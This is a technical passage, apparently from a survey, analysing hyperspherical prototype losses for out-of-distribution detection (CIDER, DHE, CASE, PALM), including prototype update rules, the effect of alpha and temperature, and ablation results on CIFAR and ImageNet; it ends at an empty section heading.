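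A plain average would also allow a bad solution. It reaches its minimum whenever the prototypes sum to zero, which happens if 50 classes sit at the north pole and 50 at the south pole, so that each class coincides with 49 others. The dispersion loss gives this arrangement a value of about 9.3, close to the maximum of 10, because every coinciding pair contributes $e^{10}$. When the sphere has enough dimensions, the dispersion loss is lowest for the evenly spaced simplex, which a later section compares with CIDER's measured angles.

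### Weighing the two losses

CIDER multiplies the compactness loss by a weight $\lambda_c$ and adds the dispersion loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}, \qquad \lambda_c = 2.$$

Ming and colleagues gave the compactness loss a weight of 2 so that the weighted loss and the dispersion loss would have similar values at the start of training. The values are similar for CIFAR-100 if we assume an untrained network maps all images to nearly the same direction. Every cosine is then about 1, so the dispersion loss is about 10. Every class probability is about 1/100, so the compactness loss is about $\log 100 = 4.6$, or 9.2 after doubling.

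They also varied the weight in experiments on CIFAR-100. Detection was fairly stable for values from 0.5 to 2 and best between 1 and 2. They measured this on the same five OOD sets used for their main results, so the range may not carry over to other unfamiliar inputs.

### Why wider gaps should help

The earlier example of a fox between cats and dogs illustrates the argument for dispersion. OOD inputs land between the clusters, so wider gaps leave them farther from every prototype, and a distance score can separate them from ID inputs.

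Widening the gap between prototypes can make a detector reject an image it would otherwise accept. Suppose that 95% of cat and dog photographs lie within 35° of their own prototype, so the detector accepts anything within 35° of either one. If the prototypes are 60° apart, a fox midway between them is 30° from each, and the detector accepts it. Moving the prototypes to 90° apart puts the midway fox 45° from each, so the detector rejects it. The straight-line distance from the fox to either prototype increases from 0.52 to 0.77.

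Widening the gap helps most at the midpoint, and even there the fox's distance from the nearest prototype grows by only half as much as the gap. If the fox lands a tenth of the way from dog to cat, it is 6° from dog when the prototypes are 60° apart and 9° when they are 90° apart, and the detector accepts it both times. At the 90° spacing, the detector rejects only inputs on the middle 20° of the arc between the prototypes. Tighter clusters can have the same effect without moving the prototypes. If 95% of ID photographs lay within 25° of their prototypes, the detector would reject the midway fox even at the 60° spacing.

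Each step of the argument depends on where real inputs land. In Ming and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, the average OOD input is about 64° from its nearest prototype, while the midpoint between two typical CIDER prototypes is only about 44° from each. Most OOD inputs therefore don't lie on the arc between two classes. A point that mixes five perpendicular prototypes equally is 63° from each of them, so these inputs are "between the clusters" only if that includes mixtures of many classes. Images from CIFAR-100, the one near-OOD set in that comparison, are closer, at about 53°.

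The last step also requires ID images to stay near their own cluster. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that most ImageNet training features do, but some lie far from their cluster and close to OOD features. A near-OOD input can be close enough to these outliers to score higher than some ID inputs. The dispersion loss moves the cluster centres but does not pull the outliers in.

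### An input that resembles one class

The argument fails when an unfamiliar input shares nearly all its features with one known class. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

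A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by their fur, eyes and legs, which dogs also have. Training on these classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. If it places a dog 5° from the cat prototype, moving the airplane and truck prototypes farther away does not change that angle. Li and colleagues' network was a standard supervised classifier, not a CIDER model, so the experiment does not show how well CIDER would do here. But the dispersion loss uses only the known classes, so it does not directly train the network to tell cats from dogs either.

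A network that has to tell cats from dogs must learn finer features, some of which may also distinguish foxes from both. Ming and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that dispersion helps with such similar OOD images, though less than with plainly different ones. With CIFAR-100 images as OOD, the average angle from the nearest prototype exceeded that of ID images by 24° under SupCon and by 31° under CIDER. With LSUN, the gap grew from 29° to 48°.

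Li and colleagues found overlapping features in larger networks too. For each of four ImageNet models and each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features. Real detectors can't train on the OOD features they will be tested on, yet even with this advantage the classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any score computed from those features. That goes a little too far, since a curved boundary might separate the groups better.

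They also found that a distance score includes many directions that don't help detection. Keeping only the most useful principal components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best components depended on the OOD set. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that worked best for one set of unfamiliar ImageNet-style photographs made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. A change to the features that improves detection of one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore make another kind harder to detect.

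### What the loss terms contribute on CIFAR-100

Ming and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with each loss alone and with both. The table shows the AUROC (%) on each test set and the accuracy on the known classes.

| Test set | Compactness only | Dispersion only | Both | Change from adding dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 85.75 | 69.81 | 96.33 | +10.58 |
| SVHN | 91.33 | 46.48 | 95.16 | +3.83 |
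| Textures | 87.21 | 44.26 | 90.42 | +3.21 |
| iSUN | 84.45 | 54.99 | 82.98 | −1.47 |
| Places365 | 79.63 | 54.76 | 73.43 | −6.20 |
| Average | 85.67 | 54.06 | 87.67 | +2.00 |
| Accuracy on known classes | 75.19 | 2.03 | 75.35 | +0.16 |

Training with the dispersion loss alone gives an average AUROC close to chance and an accuracy of 2.03%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. This is because no term pulls images toward their own prototypes. The compactness loss alone gives nearly the same accuracy as both losses together, so dispersion matters mainly for detection.

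Dispersion raises the average by 2 points, but it improves results on only three test sets and worsens them on two. Without LSUN, the average over the other four falls slightly, from 85.66% to 85.50%. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all consist of scenes, so the subject of the photographs can't explain why dispersion helps on one of them and hurts on the other two. The way researchers cropped or shrank the images may matter, as it did for the two versions of LSUN that Liang and colleagues compared.

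Variation between training runs could account for part of the split. Over three runs with both losses, the average AUROC was 87.60% with a standard deviation of 1.03 points. The standard deviation for Places365 was 3.90, so its 6-point fall may be partly chance. The LSUN gain is about six times that set's standard deviation of 1.80, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.

Places365 may also contain the hard case described above. CIFAR-100's classes include forests, mountains, houses and bridges, so a scene photograph can closely resemble a known class. Zhang and colleagues exclude 1,305 Places365 images from their CIFAR benchmarks because the images' content overlaps with the known classes. This resemblance would explain a low AUROC on Places365, but not why dispersion lowers it further.

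Ming and colleagues also compare CIDER with ProxyAnchor, an older prototype loss that has no term pushing prototypes apart. On CIFAR-10 the two have similar accuracy, but ProxyAnchor's average FPR95 is 34.00% and CIDER's is 12.95%. They credit the difference to dispersion. ProxyAnchor also starts from random prototypes and updates them by gradient descent, so the comparison changes several things at once. Lunardi and colleagues did isolate the dispersion loss in their time-series experiments, and adding it made near-OOD detection slightly worse.

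### A theory of gaps and false positives

The simulations in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) showed that FPR95 falls as ID and OOD features move farther apart. The OOD inputs are unknown during training, so Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace this distance with the distance between class prototypes, which training can control. They conclude that the false positive rate is proportional to $r_n/r_o$, where $r_n$ is the average distance from an embedding to its own prototype and $r_o$ is the average distance between prototypes.

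They begin with the threshold. Let $E(S)$ and $\sigma(S)$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of ID inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $\alpha$ of these inputs can score below

$$E(S) - \frac{\sigma(S)}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

This holds for any distribution of the scores, but it is very conservative. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 4.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores were Gaussian, a threshold 1.6 standard deviations below the mean would accept 95% of ID inputs. The theory therefore describes a more lenient detector than the one FPR95 measures.

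The detector accepts inputs within some radius $R$ of any of the $K$ prototypes, and $R$ grows with $r_n$. The proof then assumes that OOD inputs thin out as the embedding space gets larger. It also assumes that this space is a ball whose radius is proportional to $r_o$. The false positive rate becomes the accepted volume divided by the total volume, times a constant:

$$\text{FPR} = qK\left(\frac{R}{a\,r_o}\right)^{D},$$

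where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $q$ and $a$ are unknown constants.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about the size of the space, which doesn't fit a sphere. The unit sphere has the same area wherever the prototypes are. If OOD inputs were scattered evenly over it, moving the prototypes apart would not reduce the share of them that the detector accepts, provided that the accepted regions don't overlap. Wider gaps help only if OOD inputs tend to land in them, which Ming and colleagues assumed from the start.

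In the formula, the false positive rate also varies with a power of the ratio, not in proportion to it. With $D = 128$, increasing $r_o$ by 10% would cut the rate by a factor of about 200,000. The theory supports at most the qualitative claim that tighter clusters and wider gaps should lower the rate.

The average FPR95 in an experiment on CIFAR-100 supports that direction. Zou and colleagues fixed every pair of prototypes at 30°, 60°, 90° or the maximum equal spacing, which is 90.6° for 100 classes. The average FPR95 was 55.18%, 48.70%, 45.29% and 43.52%, respectively. Going from 30° to 60° nearly doubles the distance between prototypes, so with $r_n$ unchanged a proportional rule would nearly halve the rate, but it fell by about an eighth. As in CIDER's ablation, most of the gain comes from LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 54.42% to 14.59%. Places365 was slightly worse at the maximum spacing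 than at 30°. Textures improved by 11 points between 90° and 90.6°. Such a small change in angle is not a plausible cause, so the runs probably also differ by chance.

To find the maximum spacing, Zou and colleagues first prove that the sum of squared distances over all pairs of prototypes is at most $K^2$. They state that the sum reaches this limit only when the prototypes form a simplex, with cosine $-1/(K-1)$ between every pair. That is true for two or three classes but not for more. The sum equals $K^2 - \|\sum_i \mu_i\|^2$, so any prototypes that add up to zero reach the limit. With four classes, for example, placing two prototypes at each of two opposite poles reaches it, which is the same bad solution that a plain average of cosines allows.

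Their training loss avoids the problem, because it sets a target for each pair separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{as}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(\frac{\big(\mu_i^\top\mu_j + \frac{1}{K-1}\big)^2}{t}\right)\right],$$

where $t$ is a temperature. They call it the angular spread loss. It has the same structure as CIDER's dispersion loss, but it penalises a pair for being too far apart as well as too close. It is zero exactly when every pair has the target cosine, which is possible only in at least $K-1$ dimensions. A 128-dimensional sphere has room for the simplex of CIFAR-100's 100 classes but not for that of ImageNet's 1,000.

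The DHE method applies this loss before the main training. It starts from the average embedding of each class, spreads the prototypes by gradient descent and then freezes them. The network then trains with a loss of the same form as CIDER's compactness loss, at a temperature of 0.1.

On CIFAR-100 with the KNN score, Zou and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 43.52% for DHE and 48.89% for CIDER, and AUROCs of 87.82% and 87.39%. Ming and colleagues reported a lower FPR95 for CIDER, 46.89%. Averages over three runs are closer, at 44.19% for DHE and 46.45% for CIDER, with standard deviations of 3.74 and 2.01 points, so the evidence that DHE detects better is weak. DHE is clearly faster, taking 50 seconds per epoch compared with 131 for CIDER, because it doesn't update prototypes during training. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of spacing, since DHE changes both the spacing and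 how the prototypes move.

### Learned centres in CASE

*CASE* (Feng, Jin and Wang, 2024) had already combined a pull towards class centres with a push between them. Its network learns the centres by gradient descent. The compactness loss is a softmax over squared distances divided by a scale $s$ between 0 and 1, which the network predicts for each input. For unit vectors the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the loss is CIDER's compactness loss with a separate temperature of $s/2$ for each input.

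CASE's separability loss averages an exponential of the squared distance between centres over all pairs. The published formula has a positive exponent, so minimising it would pull the centres together, but this is probably a misprint for a negative one. With the negative sign, a pair 60° apart counts 2.7 times as much as a pair at a right angle, compared with 148 times in CIDER. CASE therefore concentrates much less on the closest pairs.

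Feng and colleagues tested the two losses on CIFAR-100 with nine OOD sets, including the near-OOD sets CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They scored inputs with ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly perturbs the input. Adding the separability loss to the compactness loss lowered the average FPR95 from 52.58% to 47.34% and raised the AUROC from 87.65% to 88.70%. Over five runs, the standard deviations for the full method were 0.93 and 0.10 points, so this is firmer evidence for a push between classes than CIDER's ablation. With the separability loss alone, the AUROC was 48.51% and the model misclassified 99.06% of the known images. As with CIDER, results were stable for $\lambda_c$ between 0.5 and 2, and the best value was about 1.

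Feng and colleagues also compared CASE with CESED, their earlier method, which fixes evenly spaced centres before training. CESED had an FPR95 of 52.47%, about 5 points worse than CASE. Feng and colleagues argue that fixed centres can't reflect which classes resemble each other. The two methods also use different training objectives, but the result suggests that spacing the classes as evenly as possible is not enough for good detection.

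## How prototypes are updated

Both of CIDER's losses measure angles to the class prototypes, so the prototypes must keep up with the embeddings as the network changes. Researchers recompute each class's mean embedding, keep a moving average of recent embeddings, train the prototypes by gradient descent, or choose them before training and keep them fixed. CIDER and PALM both use a moving average. On CIFAR-100, CIDER detects out-of-distribution inputs best when a single batch replaces almost all of a prototype's previous value, while PALM's prototypes take hundreds of batches to replace half.

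### Four rules

The most direct way to update the prototypes is to pass all the training images through the network and average the embeddings of each class. Ming and colleagues rejected this because of the computation it requires. On CIFAR-100, an epoch with batches of 512 has 98 steps, and the network changes at every step, so refreshing the means after each one would take 98 extra passes through the data per epoch. Refreshing them once an epoch would take far less computation, but by the last step the prototypes would come from the network as it was 97 steps earlier.

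CIDER instead mixes each new embedding $z$ into the stored prototype of its class:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\,\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\,z}{\|\alpha\,\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\,z\|}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the division restores the prototype to unit length. At $\alpha = 0.95$, a new embedding contributes 5% of the mixture. The update needs no extra passes because training already computes the embeddings. Ming and colleagues took the rule from MoPro, a 2020 method for learning from images collected on the web.

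Gradient descent can update the prototypes as trainable parameters, like the weights of an ordinary final layer. The compactness loss pulls each prototype towards its class's embeddings, and a dispersion loss pushes it directly away from the other prototypes. A trained prototype need not equal its class mean, so it can move ahead of the embeddings or lag behind them. ProxyAnchor, CASE and HyperTF all update their prototypes this way.

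Prototypes fixed in advance, such as DHE's, never move, so the network needs only a compactness loss.

In an idealised setting, training the prototypes gives the same result as averaging each class's embeddings. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos et al., 2026) treats the embeddings as free variables, with equal class sizes and at least as many dimensions as classes. Its loss is a softmax over cosines to trained prototypes, which is CIDER's compactness loss under the gradient rule. At the minimum, every embedding coincides with its class prototype, so the prototype is also the class mean. Real training stops short of that minimum, so the choice of rule can matter.

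### One training step in CIDER

Ming and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode. With their default batch size, each step runs as follows.

1. Draw 512 labelled images and make two randomly altered versions of each, which gives 1,024 inputs.
2. Pass every input through the encoder and the projection head, and rescale the output to length one.
3. Go through the embeddings one at a time and mix each into the prototype of its class.
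4. Compute the compactness and dispersion losses with the updated prototypes.
5. Adjust the weights of the encoder and the projection head by gradient descent.

Step 5 changes only the network. Ming and colleagues point out that the prototypes are not learnable parameters, so the dispersion loss has "no direct impact" on their updates. The dispersion loss contains only prototypes, but it still affects training because step 3 adds the current embeddings to the prototypes before step 4 computes the loss, and those embeddings depend on the network's weights.

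Suppose the stored cat prototype and a new cat embedding both lie at 0° on a circle, with the dog prototype at 60°. If a small change in the weights turned the cat embedding 1° away from dog, the updated cat prototype would turn by 0.5° at $\alpha = 0.5$, and by 0.05° at $\alpha = 0.95$. Either turn lowers the dispersion loss, so gradient descent favours that change in the weights. For a single update, with $v = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)z$ and $\mu' = v/\|v\|$, the chain rule gives

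$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\|v\|}\,\big(I - \mu'\mu'^\top\big)\,\nabla_{\mu'}\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}.$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the prototype's gradient that points along the prototype, because rescaling to length one cancels any change in that direction. The rest of the gradient is multiplied by roughly $1-\alpha$.

Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) state in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that PALM's gradients reach the network's weights through the prototypes. At the end of each step, the algorithm detaches the prototypes from the gradient calculation, so they act as constants for the next batch. The order of CIDER's steps suggests that its gradients take the same route, and the CIFAR-100 ablation supports this inference. If the dispersion loss had no gradient, adding it would change the results only by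 chance, and the gain on LSUN was too large to be explained that way.

The compactness loss also contains the updated prototypes, so its gradients may pass through them to the recent embeddings too. The loss for a cat embedding would then pull other recent cat embeddings towards it and push recent dog embeddings away, much as SupCon does. CIDER's pseudocode does not specify whether gradients pass through the prototypes in this loss.

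### What alpha controls

CIDER updates a class's prototype once for each embedding of that class in the batch. A batch of 1,024 embeddings includes about 10 per class on CIFAR-100 and 102 per class on CIFAR-10. Ignoring the rescaling, which matters little when the embeddings of a class point in similar directions, the old prototype has weight $\alpha^n$ after $n$ updates, and the current batch has the remaining $1-\alpha^n$.

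That remainder, $1-\alpha^n$, also determines how strongly the dispersion loss acts on the network. If a change in the weights turned all $n$ cat embeddings in the batch by 1°, the cat prototype would turn by about $1-\alpha^n$ degrees. So $\alpha$ sets both how stale the prototypes are and how strongly the dispersion loss affects the weights. This is an inference from the update rule; Ming and colleagues treat $\alpha$ only as a factor to tune.

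| Method and training set | Alpha | Updates per prototype per batch | Share left from the old prototype | Share from the current batch, and strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| CIDER, CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 10 | 59% | 41% |
| CIDER, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 102 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| CIDER, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 102 | 36% | 64% |
| PALM, CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

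The PALM row assumes that the weights in its update sum to one, which may not hold, as explained below.

A low $\alpha$ makes the prototype noisy, because it then averages very few embeddings. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the last embedding in the batch supplies half of the prototype and the last four supply 94%. A moving average is about as noisy as a plain average of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ embeddings, which is 3 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 39 at 0.95 and 199 at 0.99. On CIFAR-10, CIDER's embeddings lie about 21° from their prototype. If embeddings scattered independently by that much, an average of 3 would typically be 13° from the true centre, and an average of 39 would be 4° from it.

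The same weights determine how strongly the dispersion loss pushes each image's embedding. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss acts almost entirely on the last few embeddings of each class, so the order of images within the batch matters. At $\alpha = 0.95$, it acts much more evenly on the ten embeddings.

### The best alpha for CIDER

Ming and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best on CIFAR-100 and that values from 0.95 to 0.99 worked best on CIFAR-10. Detection stayed competitive over a wide range of $\alpha$. They chose the CIFAR-100 value based on its results on the five OOD sets, so their main result, an FPR95 of 46.89%, is slightly optimistic.

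CIDER's best values of $\alpha$ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are far apart, but they give the current batch a similar share of each prototype, between 64% and 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on CIFAR-100. Using CIFAR-10's value of 0.95 on CIFAR-100 would reduce the share to 41%, because each class appears only a tenth as often. CIDER therefore seems to do best when most of each prototype comes from the current batch.

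These results do not show whether fresh prototypes help because they are up to date or because they transmit a stronger push from the dispersion loss. The loss-weight experiment suggests that the push is not the main reason. Detection stayed fairly stable when the relative weight of the dispersion loss changed by a factor of four, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.95 weakens the push by a factor of only 2.4. A direct test would keep $\alpha$ at 0.95 and multiply the dispersion loss by 2.4, which would restore the push but leave the prototypes stale.

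If the prototype needs to be refreshed with each batch, the best $\alpha$ should also depend on the batch size. With batches of 2,048 images, each CIFAR-100 class would have about 41 embeddings per batch. An $\alpha$ of 0.85 would then leave the old prototype with about 0.1% of the weight, the same as 0.5 does with batches of 512, and the new prototype would average about 12 embeddings instead of 3. Ming and colleagues found that CIDER outperformed SupCon at each of several batch sizes, but those results do not give the best $\alpha$ for each size.

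### Why PALM uses a much higher alpha

PALM gives each class six prototypes and divides each image among them with weights that depend on how close they are. It updates every prototype once per batch:

$$p_k \leftarrow \operatorname{Normalize}\Big(\alpha\,p_k + (1-\alpha)\sum_i w_{ik}\,z_i\Big),$$

where the sum covers the images of that class in the batch and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of image $i$ for prototype $k$. Lu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.999.

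How fast a prototype changes depends on the scale of the weights. If the weights for each prototype sum to one, the share of old content halves every 693 batches, or about 7 epochs. The constraint that Lu and colleagues publish makes them sum to one sixth, so each batch counts for less and the half-life is about 43 epochs. If an implementation rescales the weights so that each image's weights sum to one, the half-life on CIFAR-100 is about 4 epochs. Under any of these scalings, one batch supplies less than 0.2% of a prototype, but the prototypes still change a lot over the 500 epochs of training.

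By the earlier argument, the push between PALM's prototypes should be hundreds of times weaker than CIDER's. PALM's loss for pushing prototypes apart still appears to help, since FPR95 was 33.77% without it and 28.02% with it. This 5.75-point difference may be partly chance, because it is only about one and a half times the 3.88-point standard deviation that Lu and colleagues found between runs. If the benefit is real, either the gradient is larger than the formula implies or a very weak push is enough over 500 epochs.

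Lu and colleagues report that a higher $\alpha$ improved detection and that its exact value hardly mattered once it was large enough. They attribute this to the need for consistent assignments. An image's weights depend on where the prototypes are, so if the prototypes jump between batches, the same image gets different targets. CIDER avoids this problem because an image's label alone determines its prototype.

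The small number of images per prototype is probably another reason. A CIFAR-100 class has about ten embeddings in a batch, which PALM divides among six prototypes, so each gets fewer than two. A prototype that followed the current batch closely, as CIDER's do, would mostly reflect one or two images. Averaging over hundreds of batches reduces this noise, but the prototype then lags behind the current embeddings. The two methods also differ in their losses, so neither set of experiments shows how much each reason contributes.

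### Where the prototypes start

The initial prototypes hardly matter for CIDER at $\alpha = 0.5$, because one batch replaces them almost completely. In PALM, the prototypes start in random directions and keep about 90% of their initial value after the first epoch if the weights sum to one. Early in training, PALM therefore pulls images towards nearly fixed random targets.

Lu and colleagues compared two ways of drawing these random directions on CIFAR-100. Drawing values from a uniform distribution, their default, gave an average FPR95 of 28.02% and an AUROC of 93.82%, while a normal distribution gave 30.69% and 92.77%. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Uniform values did better on Textures, by 7.5 points of FPR95, and slightly worse on SVHN.

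Normal and uniform initialization may space the prototypes very differently. In 128 dimensions, prototypes drawn from a normal distribution start nearly perpendicular to one another. If the uniform values run from 0 to 1, every coordinate is positive, and two prototypes start only about 41° apart. Similar results from such different starts would mean that PALM can spread its prototypes during training even though each moves slowly.

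### Moving average or gradient descent

Ming and colleagues compared the moving average with learnable prototypes on CIFAR-10, running each three times with otherwise identical settings. The moving average had a mean FPR95 of 12.57%, 5.08 points lower than learnable prototypes. The gap is about four times the standard deviation of the moving-average runs (1.31 points), so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The AUROC gap was smaller, with 97.56% for the moving average and 96.84% for learnable prototypes, and on Textures the two were nearly identical (97.39% and 97.38%).

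Ming and colleagues conclude that the moving average is better and more stable, and note that learnable prototypes can be more sensitive to their starting positions. But using identical settings for both rules may put learnable prototypes at a disadvantage. The initial learning rate of 0.5 came from earlier work on SupCon, which has no prototypes to train, and learnable prototypes might do better with a different rate. The comparison also covers only CIFAR-10, where each prototype receives about a hundred embeddings per batch. On CIFAR-100, each prototype receives fewer embeddings at the same batch size, so a moving average has to be either noisier or more out of date.

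Lu and colleagues also found that updating the prototypes with a moving average improved PALM, both with and without class labels. They argue that gradient updates make the prototypes fluctuate, which can trap training in a poor solution. This argument is strongest for methods that assign images to prototypes during training. When the label fixes the assignment, learned prototypes can work well, as they did in HyperTF on time series.

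Koromilas and colleagues also obtained good classifiers with prototypes learned by gradient descent. One of their losses, NONL, compares each prototype with the batch's embeddings instead of comparing each embedding with the prototypes. It pulls each prototype and its class's embeddings together and, without a separate dispersion loss, pushes the prototype directly away from the embeddings of all other classes. On CIFAR-100, this contrasts each prototype with hundreds of embeddings rather than 99 other prototypes. NONL reached 73.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, up from 72.4% with NormFace, an earlier loss that applies a softmax to cosines. Koromilas and colleagues did not measure OOD detection, so their results leave the comparison with CIDER unresolved.

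### Class means computed after training

Recomputing class means takes little computation if it is done only once. Koromilas and colleagues trained networks with SupCon, then averaged the embeddings of each class and used the averages as a classifier. They call these averages "fixed prototypes", although the prototypes play no part in training and depend entirely on the finished network.

The class means matched the accuracy of the usual linear classifier, which takes many epochs to train, on CIFAR-10 (95.0%), CIFAR-100 (73.9%) and ImageNet (75.1%). On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, the class means were more accurate (86.8% against 84.8%). A class mean therefore represents its class well even when no prototype loss has pulled the embeddings towards it.

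Koromilas and colleagues also prove that, with equal class sizes, SupCon and a softmax loss against the batch's class means have the same minimisers. This does not establish their conclusion that SupCon moves the network towards this classifier throughout training, because two losses with the same minimisers can still change the network differently during training. The accuracy results are better evidence for using class means in networks that have not reached the minimum.

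### Prototypes fixed in advance

Fixing the prototypes before training removes both staleness and noise, and the network no longer needs to be trained through a moving average. DHE also outperforms CIDER on CIFAR-100 with the Mahalanobis score, for which Zou and colleagues report an FPR95 of 44.61% for DHE and 49.37% for CIDER. Like the gap with the nearest-neighbour score, this one may be largely due to chance.

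*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy* describes a related design, POP, which replaces the learnable classifier with a fixed one and adds virtual prototypes for OOD inputs. These virtual prototypes reshape the boundary between known and unknown classes. DHE's fixed prototypes represent only known classes.

Koromilas and colleagues tested a baseline called ETF+DR, which fixes the class prototypes to a simplex in advance and trains only the encoder. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier and two losses with learned prototypes. For the last column, they froze encoders trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on each of eight other datasets, such as photographs of food, cars and pets.

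| Prototypes | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Mean score on eight other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simplex (ETF+DR) | 72.1% | 75.4% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 72.1% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| Learned on the sphere (NormFace) | 72.4% | 76.4% | 68.7% |
| Learned on the sphere (NONL) | 73.6% | 76.5% | 70.7% |

The fixed simplex matched the ordinary classifier on the classes it was trained on, but its features were much less useful for new ones. On the car dataset, where the classes are car models, its accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 25.9% for the ordinary classifier and 38.1% for NONL. Features that separate new classes poorly from one another may also separate them poorly from known classes, which would hurt near-OOD detection. Koromilas and colleagues did not test this. Their robustness experiment uses ImageNet pictures corrupted by noise, blur and other changes, which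 are still ID.

The poor transfer may come from the loss rather than the fixed prototypes. ETF+DR uses a different training loss from the other methods, and its features ended up far from their class vectors. The mean squared distance on CIFAR-100 training images was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for NormFace. If both vectors have length one, these distances correspond to angles of about 45° and 6°. DHE uses a softmax over cosines, as NormFace does, so its embeddings may follow their fixed prototypes more closely than ETF+DR's features did.

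The speed advantage of fixed prototypes also depends on the implementation. Zou and colleagues found that CIDER took about 2.6 times as long per epoch as either DHE or SupCon, and they attribute this to its continual prototype updates. Lu and colleagues, also using ResNet-34, measured a much smaller gap, with 19.2 seconds per CIFAR-100 epoch for SupCon, 23.7 for CIDER and 19.9 for PALM. PALM also updates its prototypes by moving average and has six times as many of them, so moving-average updates need not be slow. CIDER's extra time probably comes from updating the prototypes one embedding at a time, which amounts to 100,000 separate updates per epoch.

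## What the temperature controls

Both of CIDER's losses divide every cosine by the temperature $\tau$, and detection depends heavily on its value. When Lu and colleagues doubled PALM's temperature from 0.1 to 0.2, its average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 28% to 53%, worse than CIDER's 47%. In the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) model, $\tau$ is the inverse of the concentration $\kappa$, so it should describe how tightly each class clusters, but trained clusters are far tighter than it implies. In training, $\tau$ scales the gradient and determines how close an embedding must get to its prototype before the pull toward it fades.

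### Nominal and measured concentration

CIDER and PALM both pull embeddings towards prototypes at $\tau = 0.1$, or $\kappa = 10$. In 128 dimensions, that concentration implies an average cosine of only 0.08 between an embedding and its prototype, or about 85°, compared with 90° for a random direction. If ten classes had perpendicular prototypes and embeddings scattered this widely, assigning each embedding to its nearest prototype would be right only about 30% of the time. By contrast, a linear classifier on CIDER's features gets 94.58% of CIFAR-10 test images right.

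Ming and colleagues measured the spread on those test images and found an average angle of 21.35° between an embedding and its prototype, a cosine of 0.931. The estimate of $\kappa$ from the vMF section then gives

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.931\,(128 - 0.867)}{1 - 0.867} \approx 890.$$

That corresponds to a temperature of about 0.001, roughly ninety times lower than the one CIDER uses. The estimate depends on the number of dimensions, and trained embeddings may occupy only a few of the 128. If they occupied ten, the estimated concentration would fall to 64, still about six times the nominal value of 10. A concentration of 10 gives clusters about as tight as CIDER's only on a sphere in three dimensions.

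Changing $\kappa$ to 890 would not turn the clusters into vMF distributions either. In 128 dimensions, nearly all embeddings from such a distribution lie between 17° and 26° from the prototype, with almost none closer because the sphere has so little area there. But when Lu and colleagues plotted the cosine between CIFAR-100 images and their nearest CIDER prototype, some values were near zero, almost a right angle. No single vMF distribution in 128 dimensions has both a tight core and a tail like that, since the standard deviation of the cosine never exceeds about 0.09.

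CIDER and PALM therefore use vMF classifiers, but training does not fit $\kappa$ to the embeddings. Ming and colleagues took $\tau = 0.1$ ($\kappa = 10$) from earlier work with SupCon. The choice of $\kappa$ matters most for density scores such as INK. With $\kappa$ at 890 instead of 10, the largest class density would dominate INK's sum, and the score would depend almost entirely on the cosine to the nearest prototype.

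### The scale of the gradient

The gradient of the compactness loss carries a factor of $1/\tau$. For an embedding exactly midway between two prototypes and far from all the others, the softmax gives each of the two classes a probability of one half at every temperature. The temperature then affects the gradient only through this factor, which changes its size but not its direction. At $\tau = 0.2$ the gradient is half as large as at 0.1.

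A different learning rate could offset the $1/\tau$ factor in the gradient, as could multiplying the loss by $\tau$. Experiments that vary $\tau$ at a fixed learning rate mix the change in step size with the temperature's other effects. PALM's default learning rate is 0.5. If Lu and colleagues kept it throughout their temperature sweep, the steps for ambiguous images at $\tau = 0.3$ were as small as they would be at $\tau = 0.1$ with a learning rate of 0.17. Ming and colleagues found that CIDER detects out-of-distribution inputs less well when the initial learning rate is small, such as 0.1. Small steps may therefore partly explain why PALM performs worse at a high temperature.

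### Where the pull fades

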